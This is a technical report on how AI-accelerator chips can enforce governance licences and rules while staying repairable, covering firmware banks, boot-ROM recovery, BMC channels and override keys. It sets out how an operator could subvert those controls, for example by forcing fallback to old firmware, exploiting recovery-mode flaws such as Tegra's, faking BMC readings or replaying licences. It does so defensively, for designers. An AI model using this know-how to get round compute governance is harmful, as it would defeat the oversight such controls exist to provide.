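Waiting fourteen days before making the copy would leave version 20 in bank A on day 10, but that would help only under three conditions. Rollback protection must not yet have raised the minimum version to 21. The faulty rule must belong to version 21 alone, because version 20 would enforce it too if both banks read their rules from one shared file. Somebody must also order the switch to bank A, since the chip cannot detect that a rule is wrong.

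Faults can take more than fourteen days to appear. A firmware bug in a solid-state drive used in some NVIDIA network switches made the drive stop responding, and the sample log in the switch manual shows the failure 2,729,815 seconds (about 31.6 days) after start-up. If such a fault depends on time since the last restart, frequent restarts could keep it from appearing even in a long trial.

Two banks are also too few for a longer wait. Keeping the previous rules through one licence renewal, as recommended earlier, could mean waiting up to ninety days. If version 22 arrives after thirty days, the chip has to write it over version 20, leaving only version 21 as a fallback, and version 21 has not finished its own trial. Monthly updates with a ninety-day wait need at least four banks, one for the new version and three for the versions before it. Alternatively, the designer can accept a shorter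 wait and rely on a limited golden image for faults that appear after it ends.

The authority can instead find some delayed faults early. It can test a new rule on its own chips with their clocks set past the starting date, which would have exposed the registration mistake before release. Operators' chips could also apply the new rule in a practice mode from day 0, logging the jobs it would refuse but letting them run. If the log showed on day 1 that the rule would refuse everything, the authority would have nine days to correct it. Practice mode is less useful for rare jobs, and an operator could keep suspicious work off the chip until practice mode ended.

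### Which data the banks should share

Storing rules and licences separately in each bank keeps old firmware together with data it can read, and returning to the old bank also undoes a mistaken rule. But a fallback can also restore licensed time that the operator has already used. For example, a chip might have used ten days of a licence for ninety days of running time when it received an update in bank B. After eighty more days of running, the licence is exhausted in bank B, but bank A's record still shows eighty days remaining, so a fallback would give the operator those eighty days again.

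Sharing one record between the banks prevents this, but a corrupt record can then stop both versions, and the old firmware may not be able to interpret data that the new firmware has written. Regenscheid's draft calls for new firmware to handle data from an older version, or at least reset it to defaults. Fallback also requires old firmware to handle data from a newer version. Resetting that data to defaults would lift restrictions, as a factory reset does.

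It is probably safest for the banks to share any data that must never revert to an earlier value, including the minimum version, used licences, remaining running time and the number of the newest accepted rule set. The chip should keep this record in a fixed format that every firmware version can read, with a protected duplicate in case one copy is corrupted. Each bank can keep its own copy of the rules in a format suited to its firmware, but the old firmware should not do normal work under old rules unless the authority has approved it.

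Keys need similar care. On Jetson, for instance, both chains have a partition for user keys, and administrators who add or remove a key must update both. If a governed accelerator revoked a stolen signing key in only one bank, falling back to the other would make the chip accept that key again.

### When the operator causes the failure

Automatic fallback switches to the other stored firmware version after a failed boot, because the failure may mean the firmware is bad. An operator who controls the power, cooling and host server can make boots fail and so choose which of the two versions runs. *Asset*, a threat model for firmware storage, lists interference with updates and forced entry into recovery mode among the attacks available to someone with physical access.

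A forced fallback is most dangerous while the banks hold different versions. Once both contain version 8, forcing a fallback gains the operator nothing unless the banks hold different rules or licence records. But the second bank then protects only against corruption, not against a bad update. A long wait before copying version 8 to the second bank therefore helps an honest operator recover if version 8 is faulty, but it also helps a dishonest one keep version 7.

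A minimum version can close this gap by preventing version 7 from starting. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, reserves fuses for this purpose. However, CHIPS Alliance also lists a fuse that disables the check, and an operator must never be able to set it. Raising the minimum as soon as version 8 boots leaves no fallback if version 8 later proves faulty, whereas waiting until after the trial leaves version 7 available in the meantime.

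Another defence is to let version 7 start but have it enforce the current licence, which requires version 8. The chip would boot and accept repairs, but do no useful work. This fails if the flaw fixed in version 8 was in the licence check, because version 7 might then do useful work without a valid licence.

The chip could also record the cause of each reset and leave ordinary power cuts out of its failure count, so that cutting the power would not by itself force a fallback. But an operator may be able to produce failures that look genuine, and a chip that ignores too many failures could keep restarting a broken version forever. Microchip's *4.3.1 Assets* advises designers to consider how a system will reject invalid recovery requests and preserve evidence of what caused the failure. On a governed accelerator, the root of trust should record every fallback in a protected log and include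 the total in attestation.

Such a log is more useful for spotting a pattern than for judging one case. If 0.5% of chips in a fleet of 9,000 fail an update for innocent reasons, the authority will see about 45 fallbacks and can't reasonably punish the operator for them. If 900 chips return to a version with a known flaw, the authority has good reason to investigate before renewing their licences. But by then the operator may have used the chips in forbidden ways for weeks, and an overt adversary won't care about the log.

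The authority could instead decide what a fallback permits each time it signs an update. For a routine improvement, the signed file could allow the old version to resume normal work for fourteen days if the new one fails. For a fix to a serious flaw, it could allow only diagnostic mode, so an operator who forced the update to fail could not use the chips for normal work. If the fix failed on an honest operator's chips, the operator would lose normal use of them until a corrected version arrived, but the chips could still install that version. The root of trust or the hardware has to enforce the restriction, because the flaw being fixed may let an operator bypass a restriction enforced by the old firmware.

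## Recovery modes in the boot ROM

When every stored copy of the firmware has failed, the chip still has its *boot ROM*, a small program that the manufacturer builds into the silicon. It runs first at every start, and no update or power cut can change it. On many chips, the boot ROM has a recovery mode in which it waits for a firmware image from outside, checks the image's signature and runs it.

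The image sent to the chip can be one that the authority signed that morning, so it needs no exemption from rollback protection, whereas a golden image may be years out of date. However, the chip needs a working link and someone to send the image.

Kelly's *Hardware Secure Boot* sets out requirements for the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that publishes open designs for data-centre hardware. A failed boot must not leave a device unrecoverable, but every recovery path must still verify signatures. A device that finds no valid image should keep trying its permitted sources, such as flash memory, PCIe or USB, and report or log each failure.

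If the faulty version 8 described earlier had been unable to start, this mode could have loaded version 9. The mode can't fix an expired licence by itself.

### How the image reaches the chip

OCP's Secure Firmware Recovery standard gives devices from different makers a common way to receive an image. CHIPS Alliance's *Recovery flow* describes the version used in Caliptra, the open-source root of trust. The sender, usually the server's BMC, communicates with the chip through registers, which are small memory locations that both sides can access.

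1. The ROM sets a status register to show that the chip is in recovery mode and waiting for an image.
2. The sender reads the chip's identity and capabilities, so that it can choose the right file.
3. The sender states the image's size and transmits it in chunks of up to 256 bytes. Each transfer carries a checksum to catch transmission errors, and the chip refuses more data while its buffer is full.
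4. When the whole image has arrived, the chip reports that recovery is pending, and the sender tells it to activate the image.
5. The ROM verifies the image.
6. If the image passes, the chip runs it and either reports success or asks for the next image. If it fails, the chip reports an error and the sender stops.

The security of the process depends on step 5. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* ROM specification requires the ROM to compare the manufacturer's public keys with a value stored in fuses and to reject any key that the fuses mark as revoked. The manufacturer and the owner must each have signed the image with both a conventional algorithm and one designed to resist quantum computers. The ROM then checks that the image meets the minimum version and that no part of it has been altered.

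A malicious sender can keep the chip out of service by withholding the image or sending an invalid one. Because of these checks, though, it can't make the ROM run unsigned code unless the ROM itself has a flaw.

### Recovery as the normal way to boot

In subsystem mode, Caliptra acts as the root of trust for a whole chip. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Hardware Specification* (2025) requires the first firmware in this mode to load through the recovery interface, even on a healthy chip. Every cold start loads Caliptra's own firmware, a signed list of what the rest of the chip may run, and the firmware for a controller that manages the rest of the chip.

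Using the same boot ROM code for recovery and normal boot is attractive for a governed accelerator. Unlike most recovery paths, this code runs at every power-on, so ordinary faults show up early. Sharing it also keeps the designer from accidentally giving recovery weaker checks than a normal boot.

A chip that depends on an outside sender at every start will not start if the sender fails. CHIPS Alliance's *AXI driven Caliptra recovery flow* describes an alternative in which a controller inside the chip copies the image from attached memory. The ROM's recovery code stays the same, and the chip can start without outside help as long as the attached memory holds a good image.

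### Recovery in two stages

The ROM can load just a small image that restores the normal update service, which then fetches the rest of the firmware. *Flashless/Streaming Boot using OCP, PCIe, and DMTF Standards* (Sampath, 2024) proposes starting data-centre devices this way at every boot, so that they need no stored firmware.

The main reason for the split is to keep the unchangeable part simple. The first stage can use a slow management link that simple hardware can operate. The small image then starts a faster link, such as USB or PCIe, and uses the standard update protocol, which devices and management controllers already support.

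Loading the firmware in two stages also saves time. Sampath estimates that a 200-kilobyte image takes about four seconds over a 400-kilobit-per-second management link. At that rate, a 30-megabyte image would take ten minutes, and sending it to eight accelerators in turn would take 80 minutes. With two stages, the eight small images take about half a minute, and the rest of the firmware travels over the faster links.

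Two-stage recovery is already in use. *Firmware Recovery Protocols* (Joseph, 2025), a proposal to the developers of the open-source BMC software OpenBMC, describes it as the general pattern for devices such as GPUs, CPUs and network cards. Some devices use their makers' own protocols, and some of those recover in a single stage.

For a governed accelerator, the small image is a natural place to implement the diagnostic mode described earlier. Like the limited golden image, it should work while the hardware keeps the main computing circuits off, and it should contain no code that can switch them on. Then a bug in the small image would not directly let the operator use those circuits, although a bug in its update routine could still allow forbidden firmware to be installed.

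### Who may start recovery mode

The simplest trigger is for the ROM to enter recovery mode automatically when it finds no valid firmware. That isn't enough for the earlier example of version 21, which refused every job after ten days, because the ROM would find a valid image in both banks and keep starting it.

Somebody must be able to force the chip into recovery mode. The OCP standard includes a command that does this at the next reset. The hardware or the ROM should handle the command, because the main firmware may have failed.

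The designer of an ordinary server would try to restrict this command to administrators, but the operator of a governed accelerator can probably force recovery anyway, for example by damaging the stored firmware. The designer should assume that the operator can enter recovery mode at will, so the earlier principle that a repair must never add permission also applies.

The operator's cloud customers should still not be able to issue the recovery command, because they could use it to take a chip out of service and perhaps disrupt others. Sampath warns that resets triggered by customers could overload the controller that supplies firmware to the whole server, and therefore proposes that a device reload its firmware only after a full power-on reset. A governed accelerator should accept the recovery command only over the management link, never from software running a customer's job.

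### Physical presence as authorisation

Many computers accept physical presence as proof of permission. When someone presses a button or moves a jumper on the circuit board, the machine accepts firmware it would otherwise reject. Regenscheid's draft of the NIST guidelines calls this a *secure local update*. Such an update can repair a machine when signed updates and automatic recovery have both failed, or install an older version on a device that normally forbids rollback.

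The method protects against remote attackers because malware can't press a button. For the same reason, Regenscheid does not count a command typed into a remote console as physical presence. The button's signal also needs a protected path to the device so that malware can't imitate it.

But both the draft and NIST's final guidelines on server start-up firmware warn that these updates leave a machine open to "rogue administrators" and anyone else with physical access. They call for extra security measures around the machine but treat the details as out of scope. Regenscheid adds that physical presence may be unsuitable as authorisation where physical security is weak.

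On a governed accelerator, the rogue administrator may be the operator, who also controls the locks, cameras and guards that would limit the risk elsewhere. If a button press could replace a signature, the operator could install any firmware, and the chip's rules would have no force. The chip should not support this kind of secure local update, even as a last resort.

Physical presence can still be useful as an *additional* requirement, though it is probably not worth adding for most fleets. If recovery needs both a signed image and a button press, someone who steals the signing key cannot use this path to replace an operator's firmware remotely. But at three minutes per chip, pressing buttons on 9,000 accelerators would take one technician about 450 hours, or eleven working weeks. A button would also need a connection through the secure enclosure, which gives an attacker another place to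 probe.

An authority might want its own inspector present for a sensitive repair. Pressing a button would not prove that the inspector is there, because the operator's staff could press it too. The inspector should instead carry a signing key and use it to sign a fresh challenge from the chip.

### Whether recovery applies the same checks

*Platform Security Overview* (Andersen and Edery, 2021), an early OCP draft, treats recovery as a special kind of update and says it should never leave a device less secure than a standard update could. This is a good principle for governed accelerators, but applying it raises different problems for keys, versions and rules.

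Kelly wants a device's owner to be able to take complete control of it, using keys that replace or override the manufacturer's. Kelly also forbids manufacturers from keeping master unlock or recovery keys. These are sensible protections for a cloud company buying servers, but on a governed accelerator they would let the operator sign firmware that leaves out the governance rules.

Caliptra's two signatures offer a better model. The authority could control one signature and the operator the other, with the ROM requiring both. The operator could not install unapproved firmware, and the authority could not secretly replace the operator's firmware. However, an operator who lost their key could not approve a repair, so they would need a backup key or a way to replace the lost one. The recovery interface can also carry such a replacement, as CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* uses it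 to restore or override a damaged ownership record.

Revoking a stolen key can break recovery without anyone noticing. Suppose the authority revokes a key that it used to sign both the main firmware and the recovery image. It issues new main firmware but forgets the recovery image. The chip runs normally for two years, until somebody needs that image and the ROM rejects it. Kelly suggests updating backup and recovery images as part of revocation. The authority should also re-sign any copies that operators keep on their management controllers or in storage.

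Caliptra's fuses provide for only four conventional manufacturer keys. Kelly allows a device to revoke a key only if another valid one remains, so the device cannot revoke its last key, even if someone steals it.

**Minimum firmware version.** Caliptra applies the same minimum version in recovery as at any other cold start. A fuse can disable this check, but it also affects the chip's attestation, so the authority could detect that the check is off. Kelly permits separate minimum versions for recovery and normal firmware. Separate minimums are safe only if the recovery firmware cannot do useful work, and the authority must raise the recovery minimum whenever it finds a flaw in the recovery image's update code.

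Caliptra has a second defence against old firmware, a chain of secret keys with one for each security version. If K(v) is the key for version v, the key for the version before it is

K(v − 1) = F(K(v)),

where F is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Version 8 can therefore work out the keys for versions 7, 6 and so on, but version 7 can't work out the key for version 8. If a governed accelerator encrypted its licence record with the version 8 key, version 7 could not read the record even if an operator somehow got it running. An honest operator who needed to return to the old code would need the authority to re-sign it as version 9.

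The ROM checks who signed an image and how old it is, but not licences or limits on training runs. Those rules should not be in the ROM, because they will change and the ROM can't be updated. The hardware should keep the computing circuits off by default and let only the full firmware enable them, after it checks the licence and current rules. Recovery can then work even when the stored rules are damaged.

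### The Tegra flaw

A flaw in a ROM's recovery mode can defeat all these checks. In April 2018, researchers disclosed one in NVIDIA's Tegra mobile processors. NIST's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail* (2018) describes a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into an area of memory than the area can hold. It affected some Tegra processors released before 2016. Someone who had physical access to the device's USB connection and could force the device into recovery mode could bypass secure boot and run unverified code.

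NVIDIA could not repair the affected chips with an ordinary firmware update because the faulty code was part of the silicon and ran before any firmware an update could replace. Correcting the code itself meant making new chips.

Cisco used one of the affected processors in some products and released software that permanently disabled the recovery mode (Cisco, 2018). Going back to older software does not restore it. Cisco offered no other workaround, so its customers had to give up one way of repairing their devices to fix the vulnerability.

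Cisco pointed out that nobody could exploit the flaw remotely. That reassures the owner of a network device in a locked room, but an authority that governs an accelerator should treat a flaw that requires physical access as seriously as a remote one.

Disabling recovery mode would also be less effective on governed accelerators, because an operator who hoped to use the flaw would refuse the fix, whereas Cisco's customers wanted it. The authority could demand the fix before renewing a licence, but an operator who had already exploited the flaw might be able to bypass the licence check or falsify the chip's attestation. The authority would have to act before the flaw became widely known, and might still need to inspect or replace some chips.

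Even with cooperative operators, the harm from losing recovery mode depends on the type of failure. If one chip in a thousand loses all its stored firmware each year, a fleet of 9,000 without recovery mode loses about nine chips a year. Losing those nine is worth it to close a vulnerability that could expose all 9,000. But one bad update that reaches every firmware bank could leave the whole fleet unusable. Before disabling recovery mode, the authority should confirm that each chip has another working recovery path, such as a tested golden image, and afterwards it should release updates more slowly.

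A chip that uses Caliptra's subsystem mode could not adopt Cisco's remedy, because the chip needs the recovery interface for every cold start. A design that loads its image from attached memory could block external senders, but the flawed ROM code would still run at each boot, and an operator who could rewrite that memory might still trigger the flaw.

Some designs allow the ROM to be patched. OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* describes an open-source root of trust that supports ROM patches stored in one-time fuses. Such patches could fix a flaw like Tegra's across a fleet, but anyone who can install one can change the code that every other check relies on. Kelly forbids unauthenticated ROM patches, and a governed accelerator should accept only patches signed by the authority. CHIPS Alliance requires chips that use Caliptra to record security-sensitive patches loaded before Caliptra's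 firmware starts, so an outside party can check for them through attestation.

### Reviewing code that cannot be changed

Because ROM flaws are so hard to fix, review is most valuable before manufacture. Caliptra's code is public, so operators, authorities and independent researchers can examine it. Two consultants from the security firm NCC Group (2023) spent 30 person-days assessing its ROM and firmware. They found one new problem when they retested, and the developers had fixed all the reported findings by 13 October 2023.

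That review predates Caliptra 2.0, which introduced subsystem mode and its recovery-based boot process. CHIPS Alliance (2025) has since described Caliptra's hardware design, ROM and firmware as audited under OCP S.A.F.E., the Open Compute Project's programme for independent security reviews. The audit label alone is little evidence of how thoroughly anyone tested recovery. The project can also assign its own CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for security flaws.

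A review also covers only the version the reviewers examined, and the recovery design is still changing. CHIPS Alliance updated its description of the recovery flow in May 2026, and that description follows a release candidate of the OCP standard. An authority should require a review of the exact code that will go into the silicon. It should also confirm that the manufacturer used the right build, because Caliptra's releases include a development version of the ROM that can skip image verification to save time in simulations.

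Reading the code will not reveal every weakness. An operator with physical access to the chip can disturb its power supply or clock to try to make the ROM skip a check. Caliptra's threat model includes such attacks but excludes attacks that open the chip's package, and CHIPS Alliance only recommends countermeasures. Before approving the design for mass production, the authority should have specialists attack finished chips in recovery mode, with the time and equipment a determined operator would have.

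## Baseboard management controllers and the out-of-band channel

A chip usually gets its recovery image from the *baseboard management controller* (BMC), a small computer on the server's motherboard with its own processor, memory and firmware. BMCs work separately from the server's operating system and allow remote control even when the server is shut down, as the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) notes. They run on standby power, so the server only has to be plugged in. This makes the BMC an *out-of-band* channel, one that doesn't depend on the system under repair.

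### What a BMC can do when the host is down

Each accelerator maker has traditionally had its own management interfaces. *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces* (Blocker, Bodner and colleagues) proposes a common set for the Open Compute Project. Under the draft, the baseboard management controller can read an accelerator card's temperature and power use every second, limit its power, check its identity and update its firmware. The card's own management controller must also support a reset and a reset to default settings. These functions don't need a working operating system on the host.

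On a governed accelerator, a reset to defaults should restore only settings such as power limits, never the rules or the licence record. Otherwise, anyone with access to the BMC could lift the restrictions by ordering a factory reset.

A board that carries several accelerators has a management controller of its own, which sits between the server's BMC and the chips. NVIDIA calls this the HGX Management Controller, or HMC. Several standards connect these parts:

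| Standard | Where it runs | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Redfish | From the administrator to the BMC or the board's controller | Status reports, commands and firmware packages |
| IPMI | From the administrator to the BMC, as an older alternative to Redfish | Power commands and sensor readings |
| I2C and I3C | On the wires between the controllers and the accelerator | Data at low speed |
| MCTP | Over those wires or PCIe | Addressed messages between controllers and devices |
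| PLDM | Inside MCTP messages | Sensor readings, control settings and firmware updates |
| SPDM | Inside MCTP messages | Proof of the chip's identity and signed measurements of its firmware |
| FRU record | In a small memory chip on the card | The maker, model and serial number |

None of these standards has a dedicated message for a licence or an override. But Blocker and colleagues define a general format for manufacturers' own messages, and a governed accelerator could use it to receive licences through the BMC.

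### How a repair reaches the chip

Suppose firmware version 8 cannot start, and the authority has signed version 9. Joseph's proposal for OpenBMC would let administrators send recovery images through Redfish, the interface they already use for updates. On a board with several accelerators, the repair would go roughly as follows.

1. The administrator connects to the BMC over the management network and logs in. For the DGX B200, NVIDIA's *About Firmware Updates* lists the BMC's network address, a user name and a password as prerequisites.
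2. The administrator uploads a package that contains version 9.
3. The BMC passes the package to the board's controller, which extracts the right image for the chip.
4. The controller sends a small first image with the recovery protocol described earlier, and then the full firmware with PLDM.
5. The chip verifies each image and runs it only if it passes.
6. The controller uses SPDM to ask the chip which firmware it is running, and the administrator sees the result.

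An administrator can also update a DGX B200 from the host's operating system, which is no help when the host won't start.

### Carrier or authority

The BMC can act as a *carrier*, delivering messages that the chip checks for itself. If the chip instead relies on the BMC's checks, for example by installing any image that the BMC reports as verified, the BMC becomes part of the authority, even if the designer didn't intend it to.

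Like the malicious sender described earlier, a hostile carrier can leave a chip unusable by blocking repairs or constantly resetting it, but without a signing key it cannot authorise firmware, a new rule or a licence. If the chip has a suitable port, the operator can bypass the carrier and deliver the same signed image from a technician's laptop without weakening any rule.

If the chip accepts the BMC's decisions, whoever controls the BMC can set the rules the chip follows. On an ordinary server, an attacker would first have to break into the BMC, but the operator of a governed accelerator already administers the BMC and may be able to replace its firmware or the whole module.

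Few designers would let the BMC approve firmware outright, but it can gain authority in less obvious ways. For example, if the chip takes the date from the BMC, the operator can set the date back and keep using an expired licence.

Attestation carries a similar risk. In the draft by Blocker and colleagues, the BMC authenticates the accelerator and requests its firmware measurements. If the BMC then sends the authority only a summary, such as "all 72 chips passed", the authority must trust a computer that the operator controls. The BMC should instead pass the chip a fresh challenge from the authority and return the chip's signed response, which the BMC can't forge or replace with an old one.

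A BMC could also store a genuine licence and deliver it again, either to the same chip or to a different one. Tying each licence to one named chip and to a fresh challenge from that chip prevents both.

The designer should work out what an operator could gain by changing, repeating or withholding each message that passes through the BMC. An operator usually gains nothing by withholding a repair, because they want the chip working again. They may gain something by withholding a stricter rule, but only until the current licence expires. If interfering with any message would gain them more than that, the chip is relying on the BMC for something it should check itself.

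### The BMC as guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne consider deliberately giving the BMC authority. They list it among the existing components that could serve as the guarantee processor in a flexHEG system, along with a plug-in version called the Datacenter Secure Control Module (DC-SCM), which an operator can replace without replacing the motherboard. The module already has access to measurements such as the board's power use, and changing it is less likely to disrupt the accelerator's performance. NVIDIA's NVL72 racks, which hold 72 GPUs each, mostly follow the DC-SCM standard, so a governed module might be fitted to existing accelerators.

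The main drawback, according to Petrie and Aarne, is that the module is not on the accelerator's main data path, so its readings are easier to fake. An operator might feed it power readings from a permitted job while the chip runs a forbidden one.

Easy replacement is also a weakness, because the operator could swap the governed module for an ordinary one. To prevent this, the accelerator would have to run only while it regularly received signed messages from one particular module. That would probably require new accelerator firmware, and the secure enclosure would have to protect the module and its connector. With these protections, even an honest operator could no longer easily replace a failed module.

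The option also complicates recovery because the same module would enforce the rules and deliver the repairs. In a common-cause failure, a single fault in the module could both lock the chips and cut off the usual way to unlock them.

A better arrangement would put a small guarantee processor on the module, with its own firmware, memory and keys, and use the ordinary BMC only to carry messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest using only part of a component for flexHEG functions to simplify auditing and design. Separating the processor from the BMC would also keep login pages and remote consoles away from the code that controls whether a chip may run. The readings would still be easy to fake, so this arrangement looks more useful for catching covert operators than for stopping a state that has openly abandoned a treaty.

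### Flaws in login and signature checks

The security record of BMCs is a strong reason to limit them to the role of carriers. The most serious recent case involves MegaRAC, BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. In March 2025, AMI disclosed CVE-2024-54085, which lets a remote attacker bypass the login check on Redfish without an account or any help from a user. MITRE's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025) gives its severity as 10.0, the maximum.

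SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* reports that AMI's BMC firmware is in millions of devices and that AMI's customers include Nvidia. The security firm Eclypsium found the flaw and confirmed it on servers from HPE, Asus, Asrock and Lenovo. It also found more than 1,000 MegaRAC systems exposed to the internet that might be vulnerable, and expected many more to be reachable from inside company networks. An attacker could use the flaw to alter firmware, permanently disable parts of the motherboard, or put servers into a restart loop that their owners could not stop.

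On 25 June 2025, CISA (2025) added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities "based on evidence of active exploitation". It was the first BMC flaw on that list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. CISA's notice gives no details of the attacks. NIST's *CVE-2024-54085* lists a deadline of 16 July, four months after AMI's disclosure, for federal agencies to apply a fix or stop using the product. AMI had patches ready in March, but each server maker then had to pass them on to its own customers.

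The flaw is worrying for a governed fleet because it was in Redfish, the interface an administrator would use to send a repair. An attacker who took over the BMCs could cause an outage and block the obvious way to fix it. The attacker still could not change the chips' rules if the chips verified their own firmware and licences.

The case of Supermicro, another large server maker, concerns signature checks. A BMC should install new firmware for itself only if the signature is valid, but flaws in this check let altered firmware through. Ivanov (2026), of the security firm Binarly, gives the sequence:

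- In January 2025, researchers disclosed the first flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro fixed it.
- Binarly found a way round the fix and a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. These became CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, disclosed in September 2025.
- Binarly then got round both of those fixes, and Supermicro assigned two more numbers, CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007. Supermicro's *Security Center* lists both under January 2026.

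*Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards*, from heise online, reports that the affected BMCs accepted altered images as correctly signed, and that attackers could also use CVE-2025-6198 to bypass the BMC's root of trust. Supermicro knew of no attacks when it published the September fixes. Even a BMC whose owner had installed every update promptly was open to the same kind of attack for much of the year. If an accelerator had relied on that BMC to check its firmware, each failed fix would have given attackers another chance to bypass the accelerator's restrictions.

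Published severity scores understate this danger for governed accelerators. MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) rates CVE-2025-6198 at 7.2 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs high privileges on the BMC, which an operator already has. Under the standard formula, the same flaw would score 9.8 if no privileges were required.

Controllers on accelerator boards have had similar flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) describes one in NVIDIA's eight-GPU Hopper boards that could let a BMC administrator gain administrator access to the HMC. Six months later, NVIDIA disclosed another flaw with the same effect in GB200, GB300 and B300 systems, which GCVE (2025) lists with a severity of 6.7 and no known exploitation. The score would be 8.4 if the attack required no privileges. Neither record mentions running unsigned firmware on the GPUs, but a governance scheme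 that trusted the HMC would have been vulnerable to the hardware's operator.

Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) describes flaws in the management controller of AMD's MI300X accelerator that could cause data corruption or a loss of service. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes 18 vulnerabilities that the company's security researchers found in BMC firmware used in data centres, and nine working exploits they built.

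BMC security showed little sign of improving in 2026. In August, HD Moore of the security company runZero announced more than a dozen new flaws in BMCs from HPE, Dell, Lenovo and other makers. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports that his scans found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet, 54% of which had at least one of the flaws. Among 120,000 BMCs inside company networks, 29% had a critical vulnerability. Open-source code does not guarantee safety either. In September, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed critical login flaws in OpenBMC's support for IPMI.

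These scans cover many kinds of servers, and AI data centres may be better run than average. But a governed accelerator has to withstand an operator who fully controls the BMC, so even a perfectly maintained BMC should not have authority over the rules.

### When the channel is not really out-of-band

A working BMC can still be unreachable if its management network depends on the network that has failed. *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020), guidance from the US National Security Agency, compares two designs. Physical segmentation gives management traffic its own cables, switches and administrators' computers. Virtual segmentation sends it over the same physical links as ordinary traffic and uses software to keep the two separate.

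NSA considers physical segmentation the most secure design but notes its cost. Virtual segmentation is cheaper and can keep management traffic private with strong encryption, but that traffic still stops when a shared cable or switch fails. NSA warns that shared services, such as login servers, can give an intruder a way from one network into the other. A failure in one of these services can also take both networks out of service at once.

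Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 began during routine maintenance, when an engineer issued a command meant to assess the capacity of the company's backbone, the network that links its data centres. The command instead disconnected them all. An audit tool should have stopped it, but a bug in the tool let it through, according to Facebook (2021).

A second failure followed automatically. Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses, were designed to withdraw from the internet if they could not reach the data centres, so they withdrew and nobody could reach them, although they were still working. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools engineers normally used to investigate outages.

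Facebook's engineers should have been able to regain access through the out-of-band network, but it was down as well. Facebook did not explain why in its account, so the shared dependency is unknown. The company had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them. Once inside, they had to work on equipment that Facebook had deliberately made hard to modify by hand.

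Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021) reports that staff elsewhere had lost their email and that their digital badges no longer opened office doors. Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* reports that the outage lasted more than five hours. Facebook still thought the extra security was worth a slower recovery from a rare event.

The same decision is harder for a governed accelerator, because a network failure can both cause the lockdown and block the repair. If a site renews its licences over the internet and loses its connection for longer than the remaining licence time, the chips lock one after another, and administrators cannot fetch new licences or reach the BMCs from outside. An engineer at the rack then needs to have brought signed licences or have an independent way to obtain them.

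### What a reviewer should check

A reviewer should first check that the BMC, the board's controller and the chip's management link all have power and work while the host is off and the accelerator is locked. Some repairs also need more than a restart command. After a root-of-trust update, for example, the DGX B200 needs a full power cut that also turns off the BMC, so somebody has to unplug every power supply or switch them off through an external power unit. If the site relies on remotely controlled power units, the reviewer should confirm that administrators can reach them when the main network is down.

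The reviewer should list everything on the network that the repair route uses, including switches, DNS, time servers and the firmware store, because a network diagram may omit services that everyone takes for granted. Some servers let the BMC share a network port with the host, so both depend on the same cable. The site should keep signed recovery images and a list of BMC addresses locally, and NSA recommends at least two dedicated management computers in case one fails. The best test is to disconnect the production network at one site, including its DNS and login servers, and have the staff restore a locked chip.

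Logins must also work during that test. If BMC accounts depend on a central server, or the second login factor depends on the company's ordinary network, administrators may be locked out. Each site needs a few emergency accounts that the BMCs can check locally, with different passwords for different machines and an alert whenever somebody uses one. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) reports that a BMC's interfaces often share the same credentials, so a password stolen through an old interface may also open the newer ones. The site should turn off any interface it doesn't need. An emergency password is an acceptable risk if the BMC is only a carrier, because a thief could disrupt repairs but could not approve firmware. If the BMC has authority over the rules, anyone with the password has that authority too.

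Finally, the reviewer should check whether someone can reach the machine and repair it on site. Doors and badge readers need to work without the company network, and the people with permission to enter must live close enough to arrive in time. A technician also needs a port outside the secure enclosure that accepts signed images and licences. The reviewer should ask a technician who did not design the system to walk from the site entrance to a locked chip and repair it with the stored files, and time the whole attempt.

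## How an override key works on the chip

Most of the repairs described so far deliver something the chip would accept anyway, such as signed firmware or a new licence. An *override key* is for repairs the chip would otherwise reject. The manufacturer builds the public half of the key, or a hash (a short fingerprint) of it, into the chip. A message signed with the private half then makes the chip skip a check it normally enforces.

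The earlier example of mistyped approver keys shows why a chip might need an override key. The faulty rule set requires six signatures, but only five parties can sign. An override key can break this deadlock because it does not depend on the faulty list of approver keys.

The most useful public model is Device Ownership Transfer (DOT), although it was not written for governance. DOT is an Open Compute Project specification by Hillier and Zhang of NVIDIA, and CHIPS Alliance is implementing it in Caliptra, the open-source root of trust. DOT protects a device owner's control over which firmware the device runs, and lets the owner pass that control on when selling the device.

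### Owners, keys and states

DOT adds the owner's signature on top of any signature the manufacturer requires. It uses three key pairs:

- The *code key* signs the owner's firmware.
- The *lock key* authorises the owner to bind a code key to the chip and to release it.
- The *vendor key* belongs to the manufacturer, who can use it to clear the owner's keys during a repair.

A chip is always in one of four main states:

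| State | Owner's keys on the chip | Firmware the chip runs | Ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninitialised | None | Whatever the manufacturer's keys approve | Anyone can install a code key |
| Volatile | A code key that disappears when the power goes off | Firmware the owner has signed | A power cycle, or locking |
| Locked | A code key and a lock key, which survive a power cut | Firmware the owner has signed | The owner's lock key, or a vendor override |
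| Disabled | A lock key only | Whatever the manufacturer's keys approve | The owner's lock key, or a vendor override |

Despite their names, DOT's locked and disabled states both leave the chip working normally. A chip in the locked state is not in lockdown. In the disabled state, the owner has chosen not to sign firmware and has installed a lock key to stop anyone else from claiming the chip.

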